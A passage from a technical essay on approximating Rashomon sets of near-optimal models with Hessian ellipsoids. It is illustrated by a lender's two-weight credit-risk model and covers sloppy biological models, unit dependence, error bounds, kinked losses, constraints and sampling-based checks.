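| First weight, second free to adjust | 0.08 | ±0.149 | −0.069 to 0.229 |
| First weight, second held fixed | 0.08 | ±0.089 | −0.009 to 0.169 |

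The sum changes by 0.094, more than the short half-length of 0.067, because a step of length 1 along that axis adds 0.71 to each weight and so 1.41 to the sum. Every model in the ellipse has a positive sum, so in all of them heavy use and heavy debt together raise the predicted risk. The models differ in which of the two matters more and in whether the first weight is positive.

The scores follow the same pattern. For an applicant 5 units above average on both features, the predicted probability of default ranges from 56% to 76% across the models in the ellipse. For an applicant 5 units above average on credit use and 5 below on debt, it ranges from 21% to 82%. Few past applicants looked like the second one, so the data hardly restrict what a near-optimal model may predict for such a person.

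The eigenvalues show where the difference comes from. If q₁, …, q_d are the eigenvectors, each with length 1, then

aᵀH⁻¹a = (aᵀq₁)²/λ₁ + … + (aᵀq_d)²/λ_d.

A small eigenvalue in the denominator makes the range wide, unless a has almost no component along the corresponding eigenvector. For a given length of a, the range is narrowest when a lies along the stiffest axis.

### Changing one coefficient at a time

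A common way to check how firmly the data determine a weight is to change it slightly, hold the others fixed and measure the change in loss. For the weight θⱼ, this gives the margin in the last row of the table, √(2ε/Hⱼⱼ), which is the distance from the ellipsoid's centre to its edge in the direction of θⱼ. If the other weights can adjust, the margin is √(2ε(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ), which is never smaller. The two margins are equal only if all the off-diagonal entries in θⱼ's row of the Hessian are zero.

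To reach the end of the wider range, the lender raises the first weight by 0.149 and lowers the second by 0.119. The second change cancels most of what the first did to the scores. Someone who tested one coefficient at a time would miss this model and conclude that the first weight could move by at most 0.089. The gap grows with the correlation:

| Correlation | Long axis ÷ short axis | Free margin ÷ fixed margin |
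|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 14 | 7.1 |

The free ranges are also easy to misread, because a model can have every weight within its range and still be outside the set. Together, the ranges form what Skaf and Boyd call the bounding box, the smallest box with sides along the coordinate axes that contains the set. At the corner of the lender's box where both weights are 0.149 above their best values, the quadratic loss has risen by 0.2, ten times the tolerance.

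This matters when she wants to drop a feature. Solving the range formula for ε gives the least extra loss needed to bring aᵀθ to a chosen value c:

(aᵀθ̂ − c)² / (2aᵀH⁻¹a).

Setting the weight on card debt to zero raises the loss by 0.0032 if she refits the other weight, and by 0.009 if she doesn't. For credit use, the increases are 0.0058 with refitting and 0.016 without. All four are within her tolerance, so she can drop either feature, but not both, because dropping both raises the loss by 0.044, more than twice what she allows. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020) describes the same trade-off among near-optimal models, where one of two highly correlated features may be important only when the other is not.

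In larger problems the free ranges can be very wide. Skaf and Boyd fitted 30 coefficients to 100 random data points by minimising the largest error. That loss has kinks and therefore no usable Hessian, so they found each coefficient's range by optimisation. When they allowed a loss up to 1% above the lowest, the width of a coefficient's range averaged 2.5 times the coefficient's size, and many coefficients could change sign.

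### Sloppy models in biology and physics

The most extreme soft directions on record come from models of living cells. These models are systems of differential equations with parameters such as reaction rates and binding strengths, most of which nobody has measured directly. In the early 2000s, Kevin Brown, James Sethna and their co-workers built a model of how growth factors send signals inside rat cells, and fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, each parameter's 95% confidence interval still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model predicted the cells' responses to new interventions precisely enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of the predictions.

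The sum over eigenvectors shows how both can be true. A single parameter usually has some component along the very soft axes, so its range is huge. A prediction about behaviour similar to the fitted data has almost no component along them, because moving along those axes barely changes that behaviour. For a prediction that isn't a weighted sum of the parameters, a is its gradient at θ̂, and the range formula holds approximately.

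Brown and Sethna called such models *sloppy*. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models, with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters, to find out how common sloppiness is. For each model, they measured how much the simulated concentrations changed when the parameters moved away from their published values, and computed the Hessian of that change. In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the ellipsoid's longest axis was more than a thousand times as long as its shortest. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating important directions from unimportant ones.

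They also divided each parameter's fixed margin by its free margin. For the lender's weights this ratio is 0.6. In the biological models very few parameters had a ratio close to 1, so changing one parameter at a time would have given a poor idea of how far most of them could move.

Measuring each parameter separately can constrain a model's predictions less than fitting the whole model to data. Gutenkunst and colleagues tested this on a prediction of the growth-factor model that involves 24 of the 48 parameters. To match the precision of Brown's fit, all 24 measurements would need to be accurate to within 25%. If one reaction rate was uncertain over a thousandfold range, the prediction became nearly useless, even though every parameter was then better known than after the original fit. About 18 of the 24 parameters had this effect when left that uncertain.

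In the lender's case, for example, suppose she learned each weight to within ±0.1 from an outside source. That is more precise than the ±0.149 from her own data, but it leaves the sum of the weights uncertain by ±0.2 instead of ±0.094. Independent errors in the two weights can add up along the stiff direction, producing combinations that her fit rules out.

Sloppiness also occurs outside biology. *Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) lists quantum physics, radioactive decay and polynomial fitting among the other examples. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024), a study of a power system, states that in sloppy models with about ten parameters, the largest eigenvalue is usually more than a million times the smallest.

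A model can be sloppy even if it is linear in its parameters. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) suggests that sloppiness is universal among nonlinear models with many parameters, and gives fitting a plane to data as an example of a model without it. But a polynomial is linear in its coefficients, and fitting a fifth-degree polynomial to many points spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives a largest eigenvalue about 15 million times the smallest. As in the lender's data, this happens because one variable can stand in for another, since x⁴ and x⁵ rise in much the same way over that interval.

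Mark Transtrum, Sethna and others later studied the set of all predictions that a model can make as its parameters vary. For sloppy models this set is a *hyperribbon*, which is long in a few directions and extremely thin in the rest. Stiff parameter combinations change the predictions most, so they correspond to the ribbon's long directions but to the ellipsoid's short axes. If the ribbon is thinner than the measurement noise in some direction, the matching parameter combination can go to infinity with no visible effect. Manifold boundary approximation uses this to simplify a model by pushing a soft combination to the ribbon's edge and then removing it. Researchers have used this method to cut the growth-factor model from 48 parameters to 18.

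The axes are a poor guide to what to remove from a model. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the eigenvectors tended to mix many parameters. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026), which prunes formulas fitted to data by computer, warns that fixing a combination along an eigenvector rarely makes the formula simpler.

### Is sloppiness a property of the model?

Several critics object to the word "universal". *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz, 2014) traces much of the spread in eigenvalues to the choice of measurements. Biologists often record the same substance at closely spaced times, and neighbouring readings carry nearly the same information. In simulations with 30 parameters and 100 unrelated measurements, the eigenvalues covered only about one order of magnitude. Adding correlations like those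 in real time series widened the range to four or more.

They then took a simulated gene network with 29 parameters and searched 53,040 possible measurements for a better design. With the best 54, the eigenvalues spanned 1.74 orders of magnitude. The search used the true parameter values and hundreds of possible ways to disturb the network, which a laboratory would not have. Still, the result shows that the same equations can be sloppy under one set of experiments and not under another. Gutenkunst and colleagues had accepted this in principle, writing that experiments designed to measure each parameter separately would not give sloppy results. The disagreement is mostly about whether the data that biologists normally collect should count as part of the model.

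Another objection is that sloppiness is a ratio of axis lengths, so with enough data an ellipsoid can be a thousand times longer than it is wide and still be tiny in every direction. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) therefore concludes that it may still be possible to estimate a sloppy model's parameters. Tönsing and colleagues add that the spread of eigenvalues doesn't show how the axes line up with individual parameters, and the parameters' confidence intervals depend on that alignment. The free range directly measures how precisely a particular parameter can be estimated.

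Experiments chosen to shorten the soft axes can leave a model unable to make useful predictions, as White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) showed in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*. Earlier researchers had picked five experiments that together should determine all 48 parameters of the growth-factor model to within 10%. White and colleagues simulated these experiments with a more detailed model of 70 parameters, which stood in for the real cell, and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. A good fit would have had a total squared error of about 7,000, but the error never fell below 96,000. The parameters were still known to within about 40%, but the predictions had become too uncertain to be of any use.

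The new experiments were sensitive to details that the simpler model leaves out. That result comes from simulated data, but a weaker form of the effect appeared in real measurements of how gut cells survive radiation. After White and colleagues added experiments chosen to determine the parameters better, the estimated error of the model itself rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the measurement noise. A simplified model can thus remain adequate when a direction is soft, because data that are insensitive to a parameter are often insensitive to the simplification too.

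It also makes a good fit weaker evidence that the model has the right mechanism. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) accept that sloppy models can predict well, but argue that people too readily take this for a causal explanation. They compare two models of the cell cycle in frog eggs, one with 13 free parameters and one with three, that produce nearly the same oscillations. Reproducing the oscillations therefore can't confirm the extra reactions in the larger model. Similarly, the lender can't tell from a good fit alone whether card debt causes defaults or merely accompanies heavy credit use.

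### The axes depend on the units

All these comparisons of long and short axes assume that a step of 1 in one parameter is comparable to a step of 1 in another. Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2016) point out in *The geometry of sloppiness* that this assumption is implicit in the usual definition of sloppiness, which compares the distance between two models' predictions with the straight-line distance between their parameters.

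The lender's earlier change of units rescaled both features equally, so it changed the size of her ellipse but not its shape. Suppose she now makes the units ten times as large for card debt only, which replaces θ₂ with φ₂ = 10θ₂. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian shrink by a factor of 10 and the second diagonal entry by a factor of 100.

| | Weights θ₁ and θ₂ | Weights θ₁ and φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
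| Hessian | [[5, 4], [4, 5]] | [[5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.05]] |
| Eigenvalues | 9 and 1 | 5.03 and 0.018 |
| Stiffest direction | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.997, 0.080) |
| Long axis ÷ short axis | 3 | 17 |
| Area | 0.042 | 0.42 |
| Margin of θ₁, other weight free | ±0.149 | ±0.149 |

The models are the same in both columns, but the stiffest direction changes. In the first column it is the sum of the weights, so the features count equally, while in the second it is almost the first weight alone. An analyst who saw only the second column might report that the data determine the weight on credit use but barely constrain the weight on card debt.

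The short new axis has a half-length of 0.089, which is the margin of the first weight when the second is fixed. The long axis reaches a change of 1.49 in φ₂, or 0.149 in θ₂, which is the margin of the second weight when the first can adjust. Making the units very unequal turns the axes towards these two directions whatever the data.

White and colleagues note that a suitable change of parameters can turn the eigenvalues into any positive numbers. In the coordinates v = H^½(θ − θ̂), for example, every ellipsoid is a ball, and no direction is stiffer or softer than another. Such a change can be a natural one. If the analyst writes the fifth-degree polynomial above as a sum of suitably scaled Legendre polynomials, which are uncorrelated over the interval, all six eigenvalues become equal.

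The range of a named quantity doesn't have this problem. The sum θ₁ + θ₂ becomes θ₁ + φ₂/10 in the new units, so a changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1). With the new Hessian, aᵀH⁻¹a is still 2/9 and the margin is still 0.094. The changes in a and H⁻¹ always cancel, so the lender can report the range of a weight, a sum or a score, as long as she converts the quantity along with the units.

Sloppy-model researchers avoid the simplest version of the problem by differentiating with respect to the logarithm of each parameter. A change of units only adds a constant to the logarithm, so the derivatives stay the same. This works for reaction rates, which are always positive, but not for regression weights, which can be zero or negative.

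### Two ways to make the axes comparable

The usual remedy in regression is to *standardise* the features by dividing each by its standard deviation. A weight then measures the effect of a typical difference between applicants, and the lender's original units no longer matter. For both columns of the table, standardising gives the Hessian from her original data, [[0.20, 0.16], [0.16, 0.20]], whose axes are the sum and the difference.

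She still shouldn't read too much into those directions. If two features have equal diagonal entries in the Hessian and are correlated at all, the axes are exactly the sum and the difference, whether the correlation is 0.1 or 0.99. She can judge how strong the overlap is only from the axes' lengths. If she uses a ridge penalty, she should also standardise the features before fitting. The penalty depends on the size of the weights, so refitting with the same μ after a change of units gives a different Rashomon set, not just a different description of the same one.

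The other remedy is to replace straight-line distance between weights with a distance that has a meaning. Choose a positive definite matrix M such that δᵀMδ measures how much a move δ changes the predictions, and solve

Hv = λMv

instead of the ordinary eigenvalue equation Hv = λv. If M is the average of xxᵀ over a group of applicants, then δᵀMδ is the average squared change in their scores. The solutions v are directions as before, but λ is now the curvature per unit of squared change in the scores. Moving to the edge of the ellipsoid along v changes the scores by √(2ε/λ) in root-mean-square terms, a typical size of change across the group.

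These values of λ are the eigenvalues of M⁻¹H. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig prove in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) that they stay the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters. For a change of units, let J be the matrix that converts old weights into new ones. The Hessian becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹, where J⁻ᵀ is the transpose of J⁻¹, and M becomes J⁻ᵀMJ⁻¹. If Hv = λMv, then Jv solves the new equation with the same λ, and Jv is the same change of model in the new units. The result holds only if M is converted too. An analyst who uses the identity matrix as M in both systems of units gets the ordinary axes again. Their paper is about neural networks, where rescaling weights between layers can leave every prediction unchanged.

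The lender has to choose the applicants on whom M measures changes in the scores. Suppose she uses those in her training data, and p(1−p) is about 0.2 regardless of an applicant's features. Then H is 0.2 times M, both values of λ are 0.2, and moving from the best model to the edge of the ellipse changes the scores by about 0.45 in every direction. The long axis of her ellipse is three times the short one, but the models at their ends differ from the best model by about the same amount on these applicants. For linear regression with squared error, the amounts are exactly equal, because the rise in average loss equals the average squared change in the predictions. This is in line with a result by Dufresne and colleagues for linear models with Gaussian noise.

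The axes become informative again when M describes people other than the lender's old customers. Suppose that she plans to expand to a region where credit use and card debt have the same spread as before but are unrelated. Then M is 25 times the identity matrix in the units of the first column, and the values of λ are 0.36 and 0.04. At the edge of the ellipse, a model along the stiff direction changes the new applicants' scores by 0.33, and one along the soft direction changes them by 1.0, three times as much. Both models change her old customers' scores by the same amount.

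## When does the ellipsoid match the true set, and how does it fail?

The lender's ranges are exact for her ellipse, but the ellipse only approximates her Rashomon set. The two coincide for ridge regression. For other losses, the match depends on six conditions:

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| θ̂ is a true minimum, so the gradient there is zero | The ellipsoid has the wrong centre |
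| The loss has two derivatives at θ̂ | There is no Hessian to build an ellipsoid from |
| H is positive definite | The shape is unbounded in some direction |
| No constraint cuts through the set | The ellipsoid includes forbidden models |
| The third and higher derivatives are small across the set | The ellipsoid is too long at some ends and too short at others |
| The set is in one piece | The ellipsoid leaves out the other pieces |

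Logistic regression with a ridge penalty meets some of these conditions automatically. Its loss is smooth and convex, so any positive penalty makes H positive definite, as *ElliCE* notes. There is no formula for its Rashomon set, but Dong and Rudin point out that the set is convex. It therefore can't fall into separate pieces. Neural networks often have singular Hessians and separate minima, but the other conditions can fail even in models as small as the lender's.

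### A fit that stopped too early

Fitting software usually stops once the gradient is small enough, before it reaches exactly zero. Suppose the lender's software stops at (0.18, −0.04), which differs from her best weights, θ̂, by (0.1, −0.1). The loss there is 0.01 above the minimum, or half her tolerance. If she centres her ellipse on this point, one end of its long axis is 0.34 from θ̂, where the quadratic loss is 0.058 above the minimum, almost three times her tolerance. The other end is only 0.06 from θ̂, although near-optimal models extend to 0.20 on that side.

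A stopping rule based on the gradient's length is least reliable in soft directions. At a distance t from the minimum along an eigenvector, the gradient has length λt and the loss is ½λt² above its minimum. If the software stops at a gradient length of 0.1, the lender's loss may be up to 0.005 above its minimum along the soft axis, but less than 0.0006 above it along the stiff one.

She can correct this with the matrix she already has. If g is the gradient where the software stopped, moving by −H⁻¹g, called the Newton step, reaches the minimum of the quadratic approximation. The gap between the current loss and the minimum loss is about ½gᵀH⁻¹g. *Unconstrained minimization*, a chapter of Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization* (2004), uses this estimate as a stopping rule. The gap has the same units as the loss, so the lender can compare it directly with ε. Here g is (0.1,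 −0.1), the estimated gap is 0.01, and the Newton step takes her to (0.08, 0.06).

The gradient can also be nonzero after the optimiser has fully converged, if the analyst minimises one loss and defines near-optimality by another. At the minimum θ̂ of L(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ‖², the gradient of L alone is −μθ̂. An analyst who fits with a ridge penalty but defines the Rashomon set by the unpenalised loss therefore needs to move the ellipsoid's centre away from θ̂.

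### A logistic model with one parameter

Even with a perfect fit and no constraints, the loss may not be close enough to a quadratic. The smallest logistic model shows the effect clearly. Suppose that 90% of past applicants repaid their loans, and that the model ignores all features and gives everyone the same probability of repaying, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Its average loss is

L(θ) = log(1 + e^θ) − 0.9θ.

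The minimum is at θ̂ = log 9 ≈ 2.20, where p is 90%, and the curvature there is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With ε = 0.05, the ellipsoid (here an interval) has half-length √(0.1/0.09) ≈ 1.05 and runs from 1.14 to 3.25. The true set, found by solving L(θ) = L(θ̂) + 0.05 numerically, runs from 1.27 to 3.43.

The intervals have nearly the same length, but the true set lies further to the right. In terms of probabilities, the ellipsoid wrongly includes models that predict repayment for 76% to 78% of applicants, and leaves out good models that predict 96.3% to 96.9%.

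This happens because the curvature, p(1−p), is not constant. It rises to 0.17 at the lower end of the true set and falls to 0.03 at the upper end. The true loss therefore climbs faster than the parabola toward the lower end of the ellipsoid, where it has risen by 0.066, and more slowly toward the upper end, where it has risen by 0.038.

With a smaller tolerance the mismatch shrinks:

| Tolerance | Ellipsoid | True set | Rise at lower end ÷ ε | Rise at upper end ÷ ε |
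|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.143 to 3.251 | 1.265 to 3.433 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 0.005 | 1.864 to 2.531 | 1.878 to 2.546 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.0005 | 2.092 to 2.303 | 2.093 to 2.304 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

Rescaling θ would not change these ratios, but a nonlinear change of parameter would. If the parameter is the probability p, the loss is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1−p) and its curvature at the minimum is 11.1. For ε = 0.05, the ellipsoid then runs from 80.5% to 99.5%, while the true set is still 78.0% to 96.9%. The ellipsoid now stops short at the lower end and extends too far at the upper end, the reverse of its errors in θ. The upper error is much worse, since the loss at 99.5% is 0.21 above its minimum, more than four times the tolerance. With ε = 0.06, the ellipsoid would even include probabilities above 100%.

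It is therefore worth choosing parameters that make the loss look more like a parabola. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* similarly recommends a logarithmic scale for training settings that must be positive and a logit scale for those that lie between two limits. The θ in the example is the logit of p, log(p/(1−p)).

### How large can the error be?

We can bound the mismatch if we know how fast the curvature changes. Let K be the largest size of the third derivative of the loss along any straight line, for steps of length 1, in the region of interest. By Taylor's theorem, the true rise at a distance t along an axis differs from ½λᵢt² by at most Kt³/6. At the end of the axis, t = √(2ε/λᵢ) and the quadratic rise is exactly ε. The error as a fraction of ε is therefore at most

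K(2ε/λᵢ)^(3/2) / (6ε) = (√2/3) · K√ε / λᵢ^(3/2).

In the one-parameter example K is 0.096, which gives a bound of 38% for ε = 0.05. The actual errors were 32% and 24%. The factor √ε also explains why, in the table above, cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 cut the errors by a factor of about 10.

This bound has the eigenvalue in its denominator, so it is weakest in the soft directions, where the ellipsoid extends furthest. For the lender's eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the bound is 27 times as large on the long axis as on the short one. A bound above 100% doesn't guarantee that the loss at the end of the axis is higher than at θ̂.

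For logistic regression, we can do better than a single K for all directions. The third derivative along a direction u is the average of p(1−p)(1−2p)(uᵀx)³. If a direction is soft because moving along it barely changes anyone's score, the third derivative is small there too. Bach (2009), in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression*, used this relation between the second and third derivatives to derive bounds that hold at any distance from the minimum. Let Δ be the largest change in any applicant's score when the weights move by δ. The true rise in loss is then at least

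½δᵀHδ × 2(e^−Δ + Δ − 1)/Δ²

and at most

½δᵀHδ × 2(e^Δ − Δ − 1)/Δ².

(Bach states the result with a larger number in place of Δ, the length of δ times the length of the longest feature vector, but the same proof works for Δ.) When Δ is small, the two factors are about 1 − Δ/3 and 1 + Δ/3, so the lender can judge her ellipse by finding the largest change in any applicant's score and dividing it by three.

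At the end of either axis, a typical applicant's score has changed by about 0.45. Suppose that no score in her data changes by more than three times that amount, so Δ is at most 1.34. The true rise is then between 0.013 and 0.033 on both axes, compared with her tolerance of 0.02. Her soft axis is no riskier than the stiff one because its softness comes only from the correlation between her features. A direction is riskier when it is soft because the model is very confident about most applicants. In that case p(1−p) is small, so the scores must change a lot to use up the tolerance, and Δ is large.

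### An ellipsoid inside the set and one outside it

Another approach bounds the whole set at once. Suppose that everywhere in the true set, and in every direction, the curvature is at least α times and at most β times what it is at θ̂. In matrix terms, the Hessian stays between αH and βH. The rise in loss for a move δ inside the set is then between α · ½δᵀHδ and β · ½δᵀHδ. It follows that the true set

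- contains the Hessian ellipsoid for the smaller tolerance ε/β, and
- lies inside the Hessian ellipsoid for the larger tolerance ε/α.

Both ellipsoids have the same shape as the original, with all half-lengths divided by √β or √α. *Global linear convergence of Newton's method without strong-convexity or Lipschitz gradients* (Karimireddy, Stich and Jaggi, 2018) proves inequalities of this kind with a single constant c in place of β and 1/α. It uses them to show how quickly Newton's method finds a minimum, and proves that c stays the same under any invertible linear change of parameters.

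*Convex Optimization* has a version that compares the curvature with fixed numbers instead of with H, which gives two balls and much less information. Even if the lender's loss were exactly quadratic, the inner ball would have a radius of 0.067 and the outer one 0.2. These are the two half-lengths of her ellipse, but the balls would not show which direction each one belongs to.

For the one-parameter model with ε = 0.05, α is 0.34 and β is 1.91:

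| Method | Interval inside the true set | Interval that contains the true set |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoids for ε/β and ε/α | 1.43 to 2.96 | 0.38 to 4.01 |
| Bach's inequalities | 1.30 to 3.09 | 0.92 to 3.47 |
| True set | 1.27 to 3.43 | 1.27 to 3.43 |

The first row is loose because it applies the most extreme curvature found anywhere in the set to the whole set. Bach's inequalities allow the curvature to change gradually across the set.

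I needed the true set to calculate α and β here, but in a real problem, anyone who had the true set wouldn't need the ellipsoid. *Unconstrained minimization* states that such constants are known only in rare cases. Logistic regression is easier, because Bach also shows that the Hessian stays between e^−Δ and e^Δ times its value at θ̂. But these bounds quickly become too loose to be useful as Δ grows. If someone's score can change by 3 within the region (Δ = 3), the factors are 0.05 and 20, and the outer ellipsoid is 4.5 times as long as the original in every direction.

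### Losses with kinks

Some common losses, such as the average absolute error and the largest error, consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and have no second derivative at the minimum. A convex loss of this type is the maximum of several linear functions, so it is below a ceiling exactly when all of those functions are. Each function therefore limits the Rashomon set with a flat wall, and the set is a polyhedron. Skaf and Boyd show that if there is a single minimiser, the polyhedron grows in proportion to ε while ε is small, and that θ̂ is generally not at its centre.

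The examples in their paper show that such sets need not be small. When they fitted 30 coefficients by minimizing the largest error, allowing 1% more loss gave each coefficient a range between 0.57 and 13.5 times its own size. The set was also fairly well centred on θ̂. The centre of the smallest ellipsoid around the boundary points they computed was only about 6% of the length of θ̂ away from θ̂.

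In another example, they looked for the way to bring a slightly unstable system to rest in 20 time steps using the least fuel, measured as the sum of the absolute values of 40 control inputs. With 5% more fuel than the minimum, an engineer could choose the sign of any one input. The set grows in proportion to the tolerance only until it reaches further pieces of the loss, and a tolerance of 1% or 5% can be well beyond that point.

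The *lasso* combines a smooth loss with a kinked penalty. It adds μ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the squared error, which sets some weights to exactly zero. Its Rashomon set has curved sides as well as kinks, so it is neither an ellipsoid nor a polyhedron. Take one weight with the loss

½(θ − 0.08)² + 0.1|θ|.

Without the penalty the best weight would be 0.08, but with it the minimum is at zero. The loss rises from there with a slope of 0.02 to the right and 0.18 to the left. An analyst who ignored the kink and used only the curvature of the squared error, which is 1, would get these intervals:

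| Tolerance | Interval from curvature alone | True set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.089 to 0.181 |
| 0.0002 | −0.02 to 0.02 | −0.0011 to 0.0083 |

The first interval is 1.5 times as long as the true set, and the second is more than four times as long. Reducing the tolerance makes the approximation worse here but improves it for a smooth loss.

The kink matters less for a weight that the lasso leaves far from zero. The penalty has a constant slope there and adds no curvature, so an ellipsoid for the nonzero weights is accurate until one of them reaches zero. But that ellipsoid describes only models that use the same features.

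Zhong and colleagues penalise the number of steps in their additive models, whose curves are step functions. That number drops abruptly by one whenever two neighbouring steps merge. They therefore hold the positions of the steps fixed, which makes the penalty constant, and build a separate ellipsoid for each set of positions.

### Constraints

Suppose a regulator forbids models in which higher credit use or higher card debt lowers the predicted risk, so both of the lender's weights must be at least zero. Her best weights, (0.08, 0.06), already satisfy this, and the gradient there is still zero. But the rule cuts off part of her ellipse. Her first weight can now range only from 0 to 0.210, instead of from −0.069 to 0.229. The upper limit also falls because the models with the largest first weight had a negative second weight.

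If the best weight on card debt had been negative without the rule, the rule would hold it at zero. The minimiser would then be on the boundary of the permitted region, where the gradient would generally not be zero. As the weight on card debt rose from zero, the loss would at first increase in proportion to it. The near-optimal set would extend from θ̂ to one side only.

Constraints that fix a quantity exactly cause fewer problems, because a flat slice through an ellipsoid is another ellipsoid, usually with a different centre. Donnelly and colleagues use this to remove a learned example from their image classifier by setting its weight to zero. If the slice is empty, they can tell the user that the example is indispensable. Requiring a weight to be *at least* some value leaves a shape that is not an ellipsoid, so they apply these requirements last and find models in the remaining region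 by solving an optimisation problem.

Active constraints don't always push θ̂ far from the centre of the set. Skaf and Boyd built investment portfolios from ten assets, with no negative holdings, and the least risky portfolio, θ̂, held only six of them. When they allowed 2% more risk, the share of one asset could be anything from zero to 16.3%. Yet two ellipsoids fitted to the boundary of the set both had centres close to θ̂, at a distance of no more than about 3% of its length.

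### Checking the ellipsoid against the true loss

The simplest test is to calculate the true loss at both ends of every axis of the ellipsoid, using the analyst's planned tolerance. This takes 2d evaluations of the loss for d parameters. The two ends should be checked separately, because averaging them can hide the error. In the one-parameter example they gave 0.066 and 0.038, and their average of 0.052 would look like a good match for ε = 0.05. A very small tolerance is better for catching a missing factor of ½ or n, because the approximation error then almost disappears.

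If the excess loss at the ends of the axis differs from ε, the next step is to *profile* the loss by calculating it at perhaps 20 points along the axis and plotting it beside the parabola. The shape of the curve usually shows what is wrong. A slope at the centre means the fit stopped too early, and a sharp V means there is a kink. A smooth but lopsided curve points to a large third derivative, and a second dip suggests another minimum. The correct length on each side is the distance from the centre to the point where the curve first crosses ε.

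The axes are only d of infinitely many directions, so the ellipse may still be inaccurate between them. If the lender cares about a quantity aᵀθ, she should also calculate the true loss of the two models at the ends of its range. For a broader test, she can draw random models from the ellipse and calculate their true loss. Zhong and colleagues sample models this way and adjust the ellipsoid's centre and shape to reduce the number whose true loss is too high.

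Sampling from the ellipsoid cannot detect near-optimal models that the ellipsoid leaves out, because every sampled model lies inside it. In the one-parameter example, these make up about 8% of the true set. About 6% of the models in the ellipsoid are not near-optimal, and a modest sample would show this.

Finding the models that the ellipsoid leaves out requires searching beyond it. For a convex loss, the analyst can find the true range of each weight by minimising and maximising it over the true set, as Skaf and Boyd did for their 30 coefficients. The solutions also lie on the true set's boundary. If an ellipsoid fitted to many such points has its centre far from θ̂, the true set is lopsided.

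When there are only a few parameters, one can also test whether the share of random models within the tolerance ε grows as ε^(d/2), as it should for a quadratic loss. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* tests a version of this rule that allows for random variation between training runs, using three tasks with five to eight hyperparameters and 1,024 trained models each. The predicted distribution closely fitted the best results, over a region covering a third to a half of the search space.

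A good fit of this kind is stronger evidence for the ellipsoid's volume than for its position. When the loss is steeper than the parabola on one side and flatter on the other, the errors in length on the two sides largely cancel. The one-parameter ellipsoid is only 3% shorter than the true set, so comparing their sizes would not have revealed the errors of 32% and 24% in the loss at the ellipsoid's ends.

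## How accurate are the ellipsoids built for real models?

The Hessian describes the loss at one point, so an ellipsoid built from it ignores how the loss behaves further away. Other methods compute the true loss of many models before choosing an ellipsoid, which takes longer. Some of these methods err mainly by including models that are not near-optimal, and others by leaving out models that are.

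| Construction | What it requires | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian ellipsoid | One matrix of second derivatives | Outward at some ends, inward at others |
| Principal components of sampled models | The loss of a few thousand models | Both, and inward if the sampling stops too early |
| Smallest ellipsoid around boundary points | One optimisation problem per point | Outward |
| Maximum-volume inscribed ellipsoid | Boundary points, or repeated sampling | Inward |

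### An ellipsoid fitted to sampled models

Dong and Rudin approximate the Rashomon set of a logistic regression in four steps:

1. Fit the best model and draw 500 sets of weights at random from a box around it. Discard those whose loss is too high. The box should be small enough for about 75% to survive.
2. Run a principal component analysis on the survivors. This finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most and least, which become the axes of an ellipsoid.
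3. Enlarge the ellipsoid slightly, draw 500 new models from it, discard the bad ones and compute a new ellipsoid from the rest.
4. Repeat step 3 until the ellipsoid stops changing.

For a quadratic loss, this recovers the Hessian. Points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ellipsoid have variance aᵢ²/(d+2) along the axis with half-length aᵢ. Since aᵢ² = 2ε/λᵢ, the covariance matrix of the sampled models is 2εH⁻¹/(d+2), which has the same eigenvectors as H. For a lopsided loss, the sample can describe the set more accurately than the Hessian because its centre need not be at the minimum of the loss. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, the near-optimal values run from 1.27 to 3.43 and average 2.35, the middle of the true set, whereas the Hessian interval is centred at 2.20.

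The first box misses the ends of a long, thin set. For the lender's ellipse, a square box in which 75% of models are near-optimal reaches only about two thirds of the way along the long axis. The repeated enlargements must cover the rest, so the ellipsoid falls short of the set's ends if the enlargement factor is too small or there are too few repetitions.

To choose these settings, Dong and Rudin stretch each finished ellipsoid by the same large factor and measure what fraction of the models drawn from it are near-optimal. If the original ellipsoid is much too small, the stretched one still lies inside the true set, so every model drawn is near-optimal. As the enlargement factor used to build the ellipsoid increases, this fraction falls and then levels off. They use the enlargement factor at which it levels off.

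Dong and Rudin use a beta(1,1) distribution to draw each new model's distance from the centre, intending to get more samples near the boundary. This has the opposite effect, because the distribution is uniform and puts only 10% of the models in the outer tenth of the radius. With six weights, drawing evenly by volume would put 47% there.

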